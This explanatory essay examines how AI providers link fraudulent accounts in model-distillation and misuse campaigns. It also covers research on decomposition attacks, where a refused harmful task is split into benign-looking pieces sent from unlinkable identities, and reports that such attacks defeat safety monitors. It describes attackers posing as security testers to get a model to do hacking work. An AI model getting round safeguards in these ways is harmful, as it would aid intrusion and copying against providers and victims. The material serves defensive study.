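### Copying Claude through 24,000 accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies allegedly used the exchanges to distil Claude, or train weaker models on its answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models, but Anthropic says this copying broke its terms, and it doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

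Prompts used to copy a model are much easier to cluster than the pieces of a split harmful task, because they are repetitive. Each answer was useful training material by itself, and the copiers wanted as many as they could get. One of Anthropic's examples is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Anyone might send that once, but it becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts, all exercising the same narrow skill.

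Anthropic reports some evidence that suggests accounts belong together and some that suggests who was using them. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns. To identify the users, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through request metadata, and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It attributed the third campaign to MiniMax through metadata and infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product roadmap. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

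The copiers reached Claude through resellers, which sell many customers access to a model through accounts that the reseller controls. A reseller that spreads its customers' requests over all its accounts could also produce synchronised traffic, and it might pay for the accounts with the same cards. Synchronised traffic and shared cards are therefore good evidence that one operator ran the accounts, but weaker evidence that one customer sent the requests. Metadata that leads to named researchers is much more informative about who was using the accounts.

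The MiniMax case is similarly ambiguous. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This suggests central control, but a reseller that changed its default model would also move many unrelated customers at once.

Anthropic doesn't say which metadata fields it used, how many accounts each signal connected, or how similar two accounts had to be before it linked them. The choice of field matters because a customer's software fills in some metadata fields and could enter false values. Anthropic does say that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of various types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation.

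### Busy accounts and quiet accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes more copying campaigns. The largest, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, involved over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. The report also gives enough figures to estimate how active the accounts in four campaigns were.

| Company | Requests or exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
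|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in one day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its customers' requests | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

These averages are rough, since some accounts may have been idle for part of the time or carried other traffic. But they show why a limit on each account's activity isn't enough. Such a limit might have stopped Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's and Xiaomi's averaged fewer requests a day than a programmer might send in an hour. A provider can notice those accounts only by linking them.

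Alibaba used two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic had therefore either not linked the second pool to the first or not yet found the link strong enough to justify a ban. The move could help a defender link the pools, especially because Alibaba's pipeline added a fixed prompt to each request.

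Some of these accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A defender who assumed that a single adversary used all the accounts in a pool would have attributed the activity of three competing companies to one actor.

### Tasks that looked legitimate one at a time

The published case closest to a split request is an espionage operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations. The group used a program that divided its attacks into technical tasks and assigned them to many instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators claimed to work for security firms doing defensive tests.

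Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, at peak rates of several operations per second. No human could work that fast, but legitimate automated security tests can be fast too. Anthropic says only that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. It then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

This case shows that a provider can start with one suspicious pattern and find more accounts, even when the individual tasks look ordinary. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, so the case doesn't show that grouping can stop such an attack early. Anthropic also doesn't say how many accounts were involved or how it connected them. The operation was unusually conspicuous, and someone who wanted a few answers over several weeks would be much harder to detect.

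Cisco's security research group, Talos, reported in August 2026, based on prompt logs, that other criminals had got around models' safeguards by splitting risky work across several sessions and files.

### Similar methods and stolen keys

Anthropic sometimes links activity by how attackers operate. Its September report describes several clusters of data theft by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment. The affiliates seemed separate and had their own tools, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and goals that they belonged to the same overall operation.

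That may be right, since an attack on a large collective could involve evidence that a public report leaves out. But similar methods are weak evidence of a common organisation, for much the same reason that a shared phishing kit is. Anthropic notes that anyone can download frameworks that automate each step of an attack, and that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

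Attacks that use different tools and leave different traces at every victim can still come from one group. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that threat analysts increasingly see hackers build new software for each target.

The ShinyHunters case also shows how an account can mislead investigators. The attackers stole several organisations' API keys, the secret codes that let software use an AI model under a customer's account. They used one key for about three weeks to attack others. If its owner kept using it, honest and criminal requests would have come through the same account, under the victim's name and payment details. A provider that banned everyone linked to that account could have punished the victim.

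Another operation in the September report used Claude to run fake profiles on a network of dating apps. The profiles sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, while a smaller number of real people handled tasks such as video calls. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. Anthropic says the deception and the way the operators made money "were not visible from inside any exchange".

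Each of these conversations could directly harm the person receiving the messages, unlike the pieces of a split request. Anthropic's report draws on both the conversations and the operators' developer documentation, but doesn't explain which evidence came first. Anthropic banned accounts held by the operators' employees, along with many throwaway accounts. The operators also used other companies' models for pictures and suggested replies, so no single provider handled the whole operation.

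### One operator with many customers

The accounts behind the dating apps came mostly from Chinese resellers, and most of the distillation campaigns used resellers too. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the traffic was for distillation, or how many of these accounts are among the 24,000 that it attributes to the three companies.

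In this case, one reseller did control all the accounts, which justifies banning them if the reseller broke the provider's rules. But the provider learns little from this about why somebody sent a particular request, because the sender could be someone copying the model, a criminal or a student who couldn't buy access directly.

Linking accounts to a reseller can make a classifier's flags much more reliable. As an invented example, suppose copying makes up 10% of requests from a reseller's accounts but only 0.1% of requests across the provider's whole traffic. A classifier catches 90% of copying requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If the provider applies it to all traffic, only about 8% of the flagged requests are copying. If the provider applies it to the reseller's traffic alone, about 91% are. The provider still needs the classifier, because 90% of the reseller's requests are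 not copying.

Moonshot's relayed requests are harder to classify because the customers who wrote them had not chosen to use Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as coming from its Kimi model. One customer was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company. Another, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage that followed one person.

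Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. The engineer's request could therefore be both honest work and part of Moonshot's copying campaign. The surveillance request could belong both to that campaign and to a separate harmful project. A label such as "Moonshot traffic" identifies who forwarded a request, but an investigator also needs to know who wrote it.

MiniMax may have gone further by creating its own reseller. Anthropic says that MiniMax ran it through a shell company that hid the connection, and that it sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that the reseller's purpose was to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training. The hidden ownership supports this inference, but selling only American models is weaker evidence, since a reseller could do that to meet demand from people who can't buy access directly.

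### Resellers can change what a provider sees

Resellers can alter their customers' prompts, so a provider may not be able to tell those customers apart by reading the prompts. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services that relay requests for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The services could read each request, change its instructions and choose a different model, and customers couldn't see what the services forwarded.

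Wu and colleagues sent identical requests through the relays and directly to the official services. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. The researchers couldn't tell whether these relays had added hidden text or just counted tokens differently. If a relay did add thousands of words of the same text to every request, a monitor that compares prompts by meaning would rate unrelated customers' prompts as similar.

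Some requests made through unofficial resellers may never reach the model the customer asked for. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited 24 model endpoints from three such resellers. They compared the answers with known patterns from different models, and 45.83% of the endpoints failed this identity check. A provider that counts a reseller's requests may therefore see only part of that reseller's business.

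Zhang and colleagues also found that many people use resellers for legitimate work. They identified 17 unofficial services that 187 academic papers had used, and 116 of those papers had passed peer review. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where they couldn't buy some of the models directly. The researchers found the services by searching academic papers and code, so the sample was bound to include many academics and can't show what share of all customers are honest. Still, a provider can't assume that everyone who uses a reseller is a criminal.

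The resellers are difficult to tell apart. Of the 17 services, 15 belonged to individuals who didn't clearly disclose who they were. Eleven used open-source software for managing and reselling model access, mainly OneAPI and a version derived from it. Two unrelated resellers could therefore leave similar technical traces, as customers of the same phishing kit do.

### How large the market is

In November 2026, officials at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre named resellers as one reason for "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson quotes them as saying that attackers combine automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The officials gave no figures for either. Providers can investigate resellers' accounts, but they receive no records when attackers run an open model on their own computers.

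Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency considers current tools noisy and easy to detect but warns that future ones may be quieter. This refers mainly to detection on victims' networks. A reseller that passes requests to an AI provider could still hide the same attacker among its other customers.

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found 513 open-source projects that turn free access to AI products into a separate service that other software can use. The projects drew on 64 AI services through 1,588 routes, of which 304 (19.1%) could select among several accounts or rotate between them.

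Most of the projects (93%) date from 2026. This suggests rapid growth, although older projects may have disappeared when AI companies changed their products. Many projects also reuse one another's code, so identical behaviour is weak evidence of a common owner. The researchers found 1,828 shared code changes across 90 projects.

Hou and colleagues counted software projects, so their study doesn't show how many people use the software or what they ask for. Some people may run a project only for themselves. The study also excludes routes that rely only on paid subscriptions or official developer access, though some commercial resellers use such routes.

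OpenRouter, a legitimate service that directs customers' requests to many companies' models, gives some idea of how much traffic an intermediary can handle. *KeyPooling* (2026) includes an estimate that OpenRouter handled about 2% of the world's AI model tokens in May 2026. OpenRouter discloses how it routes requests, and Zhang and colleagues excluded it from their list of unofficial services.

None of these figures gives the share of resold traffic that is harmful. Wu and colleagues measured service quality, and they included only resellers with an English website that accepted cards or PayPal, which excluded those that accept only cryptocurrency. To estimate the share, a provider would have to examine a random sample of a reseller's requests, and the text might still not reveal the customer's purpose.

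### Only the cases that companies caught

Case reports can include only operations that somebody detected. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or investigators had found them. Data from those accounts can't show how much misuse Anthropic missed.

Companies also publish only some of the cases they detect. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Large, repetitive campaigns are easier to detect and more impressive to report. An attacker who splits a single task across a few accounts is less likely to appear in the reports, so they probably overstate how well grouping works against this kind of attacker.

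The reports also omit error rates. Anthropic doesn't say how many suspicious clusters its investigators dismissed, how many banned customers appealed successfully, or how often two investigators disagreed. If 1% of the 24,000 accounts in the February announcement had no connection with the three companies, 240 accounts would have been linked to them by mistake. The true number could be much lower or higher, and the phrase "high confidence" is too vague to estimate it from.

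Outsiders can check some cases better than others. The September report lists web domains, a network address and app names for the dating operation, so other investigators can look for the same infrastructure. It also mentions a July Microsoft report on a malware delivery method that one Russian espionage group used. The February announcement has no comparable list of indicators. Anthropic says it shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, who may be able to test its conclusions.

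Attribution to the three companies therefore depends mostly on records that the public can't see. Anthropic has good access to those records, but it competes with the companies it accuses, and its announcement argues that their copying strengthens the case for the export controls it supports. These interests don't justify rejecting its findings, especially where industry partners saw the same activity, but they do make independent evidence more important. The announcement includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax.

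## What can be proved when the service cannot see who combines the answers

Anthropic's investigators could link accounts because the accounts had something in common, such as a payment card or a fixed prompt. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues consider an attacker who sends each piece of a split request from an identity that the service can't connect to the others, then combines the answers elsewhere. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a service can stop such an attacker only by also refusing many ordinary users. The mathematics is simple enough to follow by hand, but it is harder to judge how closely real attackers and users fit the assumptions.

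### Linkable groups and coalitions

A linkable group is a set of requests that the service can tie together through accounts or metadata. A coalition is the person or people who combine the answers, whether or not the service can link their requests. Someone who asks for one piece from a work account and another from a private account is one coalition with two linkable groups. A reseller's customers who share an account may form hundreds of coalitions within one linkable group.

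An attack succeeds when one coalition has received an answer to every piece of the task, but the service can see only linkable groups, which may not match the coalitions.

The proofs cover harmful tasks that the service refuses when asked directly and that the attacker's own AI model can't complete without help. The attacker must also be able to split the task into requests that the service would answer if it saw each one alone.

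Sun and colleagues analyse an ideal defender whose only limitation is that it doesn't know the coalitions. It remembers every request, has unlimited computing power, and recognises without error which piece of which task a request would supply. A real monitor with the same information can't do better, because the ideal defender could copy its decisions.

### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose a harmful task has three pieces, A, B and C. One account asks for A at 9:00, a second asks for B at 9:20, and a third asks for C at 9:40. The service can't link the accounts.

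In the first case, one person controls all three accounts and has everything the task needs once the third answer arrives. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet, and each needs one of the answers for their own work. The wording, the accounts and the times are identical in both cases.

The service behaves the same way in both worlds under any rule. It has the same information at the first request, so it makes the same decision, which leaves it with the same information at the second request, and so on. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the service is then equally likely to refuse piece C in either world. If it answers all three requests, it completes the attack in the first world. If it refuses piece C, it stops the attack in the first world but turns away an innocent person in the second, and it never finds out which it has done.

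More sophisticated analysis of the same record doesn't help. The service could examine the model's draft answers, its internal activity or the embeddings of the prompts, but it computes all of these from the requests, so they are the same in both worlds. An output filter might still detect an answer that is dangerous by itself. To learn who combines the answers, the service needs information from outside the record, such as a verified identity.

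This argument shows that the service can't be certain whether one person or several sent the requests, but not how often each case occurs. If 99 of every 100 such sets of three requests came from one person, the service should refuse the third request and would seldom be wrong. Three requests for rare pieces within 40 minutes might well be a clue that one person sent them all. Proving that protection means refusing many innocent users also requires assuming that the record contains no such clues.

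### What it costs to refuse without knowing whom

For each piece of a task, the service receives one request from the attacker and matched benign requests from ordinary users asking for the same help. The paper assumes that nothing the service can see makes any of these requests more likely than the others to be the attacker's, and calls this assumption role exchangeability.

Suppose a task has two pieces, A and B, and an attacker needs both. Apart from the attacker, 20 people ask for A and five ask for B. The service can stop the attack by withholding either piece. Refusing everyone who asks for B wrongs fewer people, five instead of 20.

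Now suppose the service is willing to wrongly refuse only one person on average. It can refuse each person who asks for B with a probability of one in five, and the attack then succeeds 80% of the time. No rule within that limit does better, because the attacker is equally likely to be any of the six people asking for B. Every 20 percentage points added to the chance of stopping the attacker therefore adds one wrongful refusal on average.

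For many tasks, with one attempt at each piece, the lowest attack success that any policy can achieve is

attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

To stop every attack, the service would have to refuse *D* harmless requests. Each task adds to *D* the number of requests that ordinary users make for the piece of that task they request least often. *B* is the average number of harmless requests that the service is prepared to refuse. The formula gives the attacker's success rate on the least protected task.

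In the paper's main dataset, *D* is 1,998 and there are 11,393 matched benign requests.

| Share of matched benign requests refused | Number refused (*B*) | Lowest possible attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 114 | 94.3% |
| 5% | 570 | 71.5% |
| 10% | 1,139 | 43.0% |
| 17.54% | 1,998 | 0% |

A service that refuses at most 1% of these users therefore stops fewer than 6% of attacks, even if it recognizes every request perfectly.

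The 17.54% depends mainly on how many pieces the tasks have. The average task in this dataset has four pieces, and the service must choose one of them and refuse everyone who asks for it. If all pieces were equally popular, the service would refuse about a quarter of the matched benign requests. The actual figure is lower because the service can choose the least popular piece. Ten times as many users would mean ten times as many wrongful refusals, but the percentage would stay the same.

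A service can refuse somewhat fewer benign requests in two cases. The first is when different tasks need the same piece, because refusing that piece disrupts all of them. When tasks share 80% of their pieces, the share of matched benign requests that must be refused to stop every task falls to 13.41%. The second is when the service protects some tasks more than others. It could stop a quarter of the tasks completely by refusing 2.23% of matched benign requests, all for the pieces whose refusal blocks the fewest benign requests. Spread evenly across tasks, the same number of refusals would stop each attack only about 13% of the time.

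Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, had already proved a related trade-off without considering accounts. They measured how much an answer increases an attacker's confidence in a forbidden conclusion. One way to cap the expected increase is to give the real answer only some of the time and return nothing otherwise. If an answer could leak up to ten times the permitted amount, the service would give it one time in ten, and honest users would get a tenth of the benefit.

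Leaks from separate answers also add up. In the simplest case, capping the total leak over 20 answers requires capping the leak from each answer at one twentieth of that total. The guarantee therefore needs a maximum number of answers per attacker, which a service can't enforce if it can't link the attacker's accounts.

### When harmless users come back

Protection disrupts regular users much less if the service can recognise them. Suppose a company's account asks for the same kind of help every week, while the attacker's request comes from an account the service has never seen. The service can choose one piece of each task, refuse the first request for it from any new linkable group, and answer later requests from groups it already knows.

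In the best case, all the harmless requests for a piece come from one recognisable group, and the service wrongly refuses only one request per task. In the main dataset, it then refuses 91 of the 11,393 matched benign requests (0.80%) and stops every attack that makes a single attempt at each piece. In the worst case, each harmless user is also unrecognised, and the service wrongly refuses the full 17.54%.

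The requests and the service's understanding of them are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in whether harmless users return in a form that the service can recognise. Sun and colleagues also tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes. With a 1% limit on wrongful refusals, the median attack success was 80%, and nine-tenths of the arrangements had attack success between 36% and 91%. Nobody has published where a real AI service would fall in this range.

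This approach burdens only newcomers. The service cannot distinguish a student who opens an account to ask one unusual question from the attacker. Attackers who can try repeatedly also reduce the service's advantage, and with enough attempts they can eliminate it.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* showed that in a network without a central authority to certify identities, one party can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions. An AI company is in a better position because it can act as the central authority for its own accounts, if it is willing to ask customers for more proof of who they are.

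### A benchmark that matches the theory

Sun and colleagues then built a benchmark to measure how far real monitors fall short of the ideal defender. They started with 500 synthetic hacking-related programming tasks, which they ran only in a sandbox, and used nine for development. Two commercial models refused all the remaining 491 tasks when asked directly. An open model without safety refusals divided each task into pieces, and a commercial service answered the pieces one at a time.

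With no defence, splitting produced code that passed all its tests in 262 of the 491 tasks, only slightly more than half. The others failed because the code didn't work. The attack success rates below apply only to tasks where splitting was known to work.

The researchers used language models to rewrite each piece as a matched benign request from an ordinary user, varying the language, setting and type of organisation. They kept a rewrite only if the answer to it passed the same tests as the answer to the attacker's request. They then kept only the tasks with at least ten successful rewrites of every piece, which left 91 tasks with 365 pieces. They added 1.5 million ordinary requests, mostly from public chatbot conversations.

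A policy was admissible if it refused at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. The researchers tested ten policies, including one with no defence and a privileged one that was told exactly which piece each request would supply. The table gives the results for the 21 tasks held back for the main evaluation, with one attempt per piece. The last row shows an additional defender, included for comparison, that can see the coalitions.

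| Policy | Attack success | Matched benign requests refused | Admissible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.61% | 1.32% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| TwinGate, adapted | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Judge that reads a summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | Yes |
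| Judge that also reads descriptions of harmful tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | No |
| Judge that reads neutral notes about each request | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching against a list of known pieces | 93.88% | 1.42% | No |
| Exact record of all pieces supplied to anyone | 0% | 22.34% | No |
| Comparison defender that sees coalitions | 0% | 0% | Not a real option |

The best admissible policy still let 97.64% of attacks succeed, about the same as random refusals would. These tasks have just under four pieces on average, and the attacker needs all of them, so refusing 0.64% of requests at random would leave attack success at about 97.5%.

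Scores from five of the eight monitors distinguished pieces of harmful tasks from unrelated requests very well, with an AUC of at least 0.969, so poor understanding of the requests wasn't the main obstacle. But those scores barely distinguished attackers from ordinary users who wanted the same piece.

The last two rows show the effect of knowing who will combine the answers. The exact record treats all users as one coalition and refuses any request that would complete a task. It stops every attack but wrongly refuses more than a fifth of the matched benign users. When the researchers instead kept a separate record for each linkable group, the defense refused no benign users but also stopped no attacks, because every piece of an attack came from a new group. The comparison defender's analysis of the requests is no better than the exact record's. It avoids all wrongful refusals only because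 it knows who will combine the answers.

Using the exact record also causes a larger loss from refusals than the theoretical minimum, which is about 17% for these tasks. The defender has to decide as each request arrives, whereas the minimum assumes that the defender can see all the requests first and then refuse those that add least to the loss.

The monitors did no better on 23 tasks from 11 families kept out of training. Every admissible policy let at least 99% of attacks succeed. The judge that had done best in the main evaluation cut attack success to 2.54%, but it refused 64.73% of matched benign requests because its threshold didn't suit the new tasks. Even when the researchers chose each policy's threshold with hindsight, the lowest attack success was 96.29% at the 1% limit and 60.25% at a 10% limit.

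### How far the result reaches

The benchmark can't show whether real attackers resemble ordinary users, because its design makes them look identical to the monitors. For each piece, the researchers had one original request and many harmless rewrites. They reassigned the attacker label among these requests 64 times, so that each had it about equally often, without changing anything the monitors could see. No monitor could therefore consistently block the attacker's requests more often than the harmless ones. This is a reasonable way to test what monitors can do without clues, but the similar refusal rates for attackers and harmless users follow from the design.

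The benign requests are also artificial, since language models wrote them and no real person needed the answers. Sun and colleagues had little choice, because public collections of prompts don't record who combined the answers. But the numbers of matched benign requests, and so the value of *D*, depend on how many rewrites passed the tests rather than how many people want each kind of help.

This could overstate what a service must give up for protection. Some harmful tasks may include a piece that almost nobody else asks for, and a service could refuse that piece with very little effect on harmless users. The benchmark excludes such tasks because the researchers kept only those with at least ten harmless versions of every piece. The 17.54% is therefore the loss in this dataset, not an estimate of the loss for a real service.

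Several monitors were also badly limited by how little they read. Four of them, including the adapted clustering monitor and the best admissible judge, read only the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched benign request began with a long passage of background, which opened with the same 162-character phrase. In 2,488 of the 2,491 matched benign requests in the main evaluation, these four monitors stopped before reaching what the user was asking for. The adapted version of TwinGate read less than 5% of a typical request.

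When the researchers removed the background, the clustering monitor gave the same score to 2,529 of 2,533 requests, so no threshold could make the score useful. The monitor's judge was also a small open model, whereas Brown and colleagues had used a commercial one. The 100% attack success in the table shows that this adaptation failed, but it is poor evidence about the original monitor.

TwinGate's result has a similar weakness. In their earlier paper, Sun and colleagues reported that it caught most harmful tasks with very few false alarms. On the new benchmark, nearly all requests had similarity scores so close to the maximum that TwinGate couldn't rank them. Settings that met only the limit for matched benign requests blocked 43–63% of ordinary traffic. Repairing the input so that TwinGate read more of each request helped it recognize harmful pieces, but still no admissible setting blocked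 anything.

Better versions of these monitors would still face the theoretical limit if the assumptions hold. Using the exact record, which has none of their defects, still required refusing more than a fifth of the matched benign requests.

A more basic objection is to the 1% limit itself, because wrongful refusals are a much smaller share of all harmless traffic. In one of the paper's simulations, matched benign requests made up only 0.061% of that traffic. If a service using the exact record refused about a quarter of them, it would wrongly refuse about 155 of every million harmless requests, which many companies would accept to stop every attack.

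Sun and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue for counting matched benign requests separately, since adding unrelated traffic makes the rate look smaller without helping anyone who was refused. This is a fair argument, because the refusals would fall on a small group of people, such as security engineers, who would be denied a quarter of their requests for a certain kind of help. Still, a service might reasonably refuse that many requests to prevent a few extremely dangerous tasks. The theorem gives the rate of refusals that protection requires, and whether that rate is too high depends on the harm. The service would also need a complete list of harmful tasks and their pieces, which the exact record included but no real company has.

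### Why clustering can still catch real attackers

Brown and colleagues' 2026 monitor caught about two-thirds of split attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. That doesn't contradict the theorem, because the monitor's conditions differed from the theorem's in several ways.

Their harmless traffic included few if any requests for the help that the attacker wanted, so a monitor could do well by recognising hacking exercises. Including benign requests that match the attacker's prevents this.

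The attacks also left traces, since their pieces could share features because they served a common goal, and the human testers reused variants of their prompts under new user names. Role exchangeability assumes that such patterns either don't exist or are just as common among harmless users. Brown and colleagues say their own method helps under the opposite condition, when the pieces leave "repeated, semantically related evidence". They accept that an attacker who works hard enough at hiding can still get some of a task done.

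The attacks in the 2026 experiment were also longer, often running for dozens of turns, while the tasks in the newer benchmark have two to six pieces. Each turn gave the monitor another chance to detect something suspicious.

The two papers also allow different numbers of mistakes. The 1.47% is a share of conversations, not requests, but even in its own experiment the 2026 monitor might not have met a 0.5% limit on unrelated traffic.

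*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) helps connect the two results. It examines whether a service can detect many accounts jointly copying its model when no metadata links them. It concludes that a campaign is detectable only if it stands out more than the most coordinated group of ordinary users in the same week. Students with the same homework, for example, can look very coordinated.

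Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share *π* of weeks, and the service accepts false alarms in a share *α* of weeks. The service can then catch the campaign with a probability of at most *α*/*π*. With false alarms in 1% of weeks, this limit is 2% if such a group appears every other week and 10% if it appears one week in ten. At one week in a hundred, the formula sets no limit. Role exchangeability resembles the case where such a group is always present. The 2026 experiment had hardly any such groups.

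Khilar tested this on real chatbot conversations, treating each IP address as an account and adding artificial campaigns of 50 accounts. When the campaigns used prompts from a mathematics dataset, three detectors that compared accounts caught them in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In earlier tests, detectors that examined one account at a time caught almost no campaigns. When half of each account's prompts were ordinary, only one of the three detectors still worked, catching the campaigns in 50–96% of weeks.

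In the development data, however, harmless groups that ran a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts set off one detector in about 80% of weeks, as often as the copying campaigns did. The detector found coordinated accounts but couldn't tell a copier from a customer checking a model's performance. The campaigns also made up 14–50% of the accounts examined. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that had both a low false alarm rate and a good chance of catching the campaign.

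A service has much more time to detect a campaign to copy a model, which can last months, than a set of split requests, which can be finished in an afternoon if the attacker needs only four answers. Khilar shows that if a persistent campaign makes each week's traffic slightly different, the best possible test needs an average of about ln(1/*α*)/*g* weeks to detect it, where *g* measures the size of the weekly difference. With *α* at 1%, that is about nine weeks for a *g* of 0.5 and 92 weeks for a *g* of 0.05. A campaign that lasts for months may therefore eventually be detected even if the weekly difference is small.

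Campaigns that forward real customers' requests, as Anthropic says Moonshot did, may be the hardest to detect. If the forwarded requests have the same mix and timing as ordinary users' requests, no monitor that reads only the requests can separate them. Khilar didn't simulate this case. A company that forwards only its most valuable requests might still stand out.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows how often real attackers leave usable traces. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes searching earlier prompts for ones that share a hidden goal, but its experiments don't show how common split attacks are in practice, since that would require private logs. The paper therefore presents its method as a way to decide what to investigate, not as a complete defence.

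Companies could use their own logs to check how many ordinary users want each rare kind of help and how many of those users return under recognisable accounts. They could also combine the content of prompts with any links they already have. When Khilar supplied 30% of a campaign's accounts as known members, comparing the prompts recovered 96–100% of all its accounts, but this test used thresholds chosen with hindsight and assumed that the campaign's size was known.

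## Telling one adversary from many users

Sun and colleagues proved that request records alone can't always show whether one person is collecting the answers. A service can look for other evidence, such as the internet connection, bank card or passport used for each account. An investigator must still work out from this evidence how likely it is that one person controls all the accounts.

| Evidence | What it links | How separate people can produce the same link | Cost in privacy and access |
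|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | Accounts that use one connection | Mobile carriers, universities, offices and VPNs give many people one address | Reveals rough location and penalises people on shared connections |
| Device or client fingerprint | Accounts that use one device or identical setups | Employers issue identical laptops, and many people use the same software | Lets a service follow someone between work and private accounts |
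| Payment method | Accounts with one payer | Families, employers and resellers pay for other people | Excludes people without a suitable card |
| Verified identity | Accounts that one person verified | People lend accounts, and thieves hijack them | Requires a government ID and often a selfie |
| Synchronised timing | Accounts that follow one schedule | Classes, office shifts and scheduled software | Requires long records of when people are active |
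| Reused output | One account's answer and another's prompt | Colleagues share files, and people post answers online | Requires comparing customers' conversations |

The absence of a link is much weaker evidence. One person may have two cards and two internet connections for perfectly ordinary reasons.

### How many people share an address

IPv4, the older but still common internet address system, allows only 4.3 billion addresses. Many internet providers cope with the shortage through carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts many customers behind one public address. Giotsas and Fayed say in *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 study for Cloudflare, that one address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users. Unlike a VPN, which users choose, CGNAT is the provider's choice, and customers usually don't know about it.

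Suppose 1,000 people share an address, and nine of them have accounts with an AI service. One person has two accounts, and the other eight have one each. The ten accounts form 45 pairs, and only one of those pairs (2%) has a single owner.

Sharing IP addresses is most common where they are scarcest. Decades ago, registries gave the largest blocks of addresses to organisations in North America and Europe, so much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on CGNAT. Giotsas and Fayed also found signs that more people share each address in Africa than elsewhere. A rule that treats a shared address as suspicious will therefore wrongly flag people in these regions more often.

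Some websites already seem to mistake many users behind one address for a single abusive user. Cloudflare's customers limited the rate of requests from CGNAT addresses, which many users share, three times as often as from others. Yet bots' share of requests was about the same at the typical address of each kind (4.8% and 4.7%), and lower on average at CGNAT addresses (7% against 13.1%). Giotsas and Fayed think CGNAT addresses are probably limited more often because many users' requests add up at one address. They didn't measure how many of the limited requests came from honest users.

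A service can partly correct for this by working out which addresses many people share. The researchers trained a classifier on about 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses and nearly 900,000 others. The classifier learned from differences in how the addresses are used, since a thousand people use more varied software and visit more varied sites than one household does. It was 98% accurate on test data. But some of the labels came from internet providers that put words such as "cgnat" in their network records, so accuracy may be lower for providers that don't.

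Busy addresses also account for much of the web's traffic. PPC Land reports that in a Stanford study of about 195.8 million addresses on one day in February 2025, 5% of the addresses sent 55% of requests. Some of those busy addresses may have had only a few very active users. Still, an investigator who starts from a suspicious request is much more likely to reach a busy address than one who picks addresses at random.

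### Devices, cards and copied answers

A shared browser version is weak evidence that two accounts belong to one person, and Cloudflare points out that one person may also use several browsers. Identifiers stored on a device are stronger evidence. If two accounts share a browser cookie, they were probably used in the same browser, though it may have been on a library computer shared by many people. Developers' requests often provide less evidence, because two customers of the same coding tool may send identical technical details.

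A shared payment card correctly links accounts to one payer, but it doesn't show that the payer wrote the prompts. An employer may pay for 500 people who ask unrelated questions, and the reseller network of more than 20,000 accounts had one controller but many customers.

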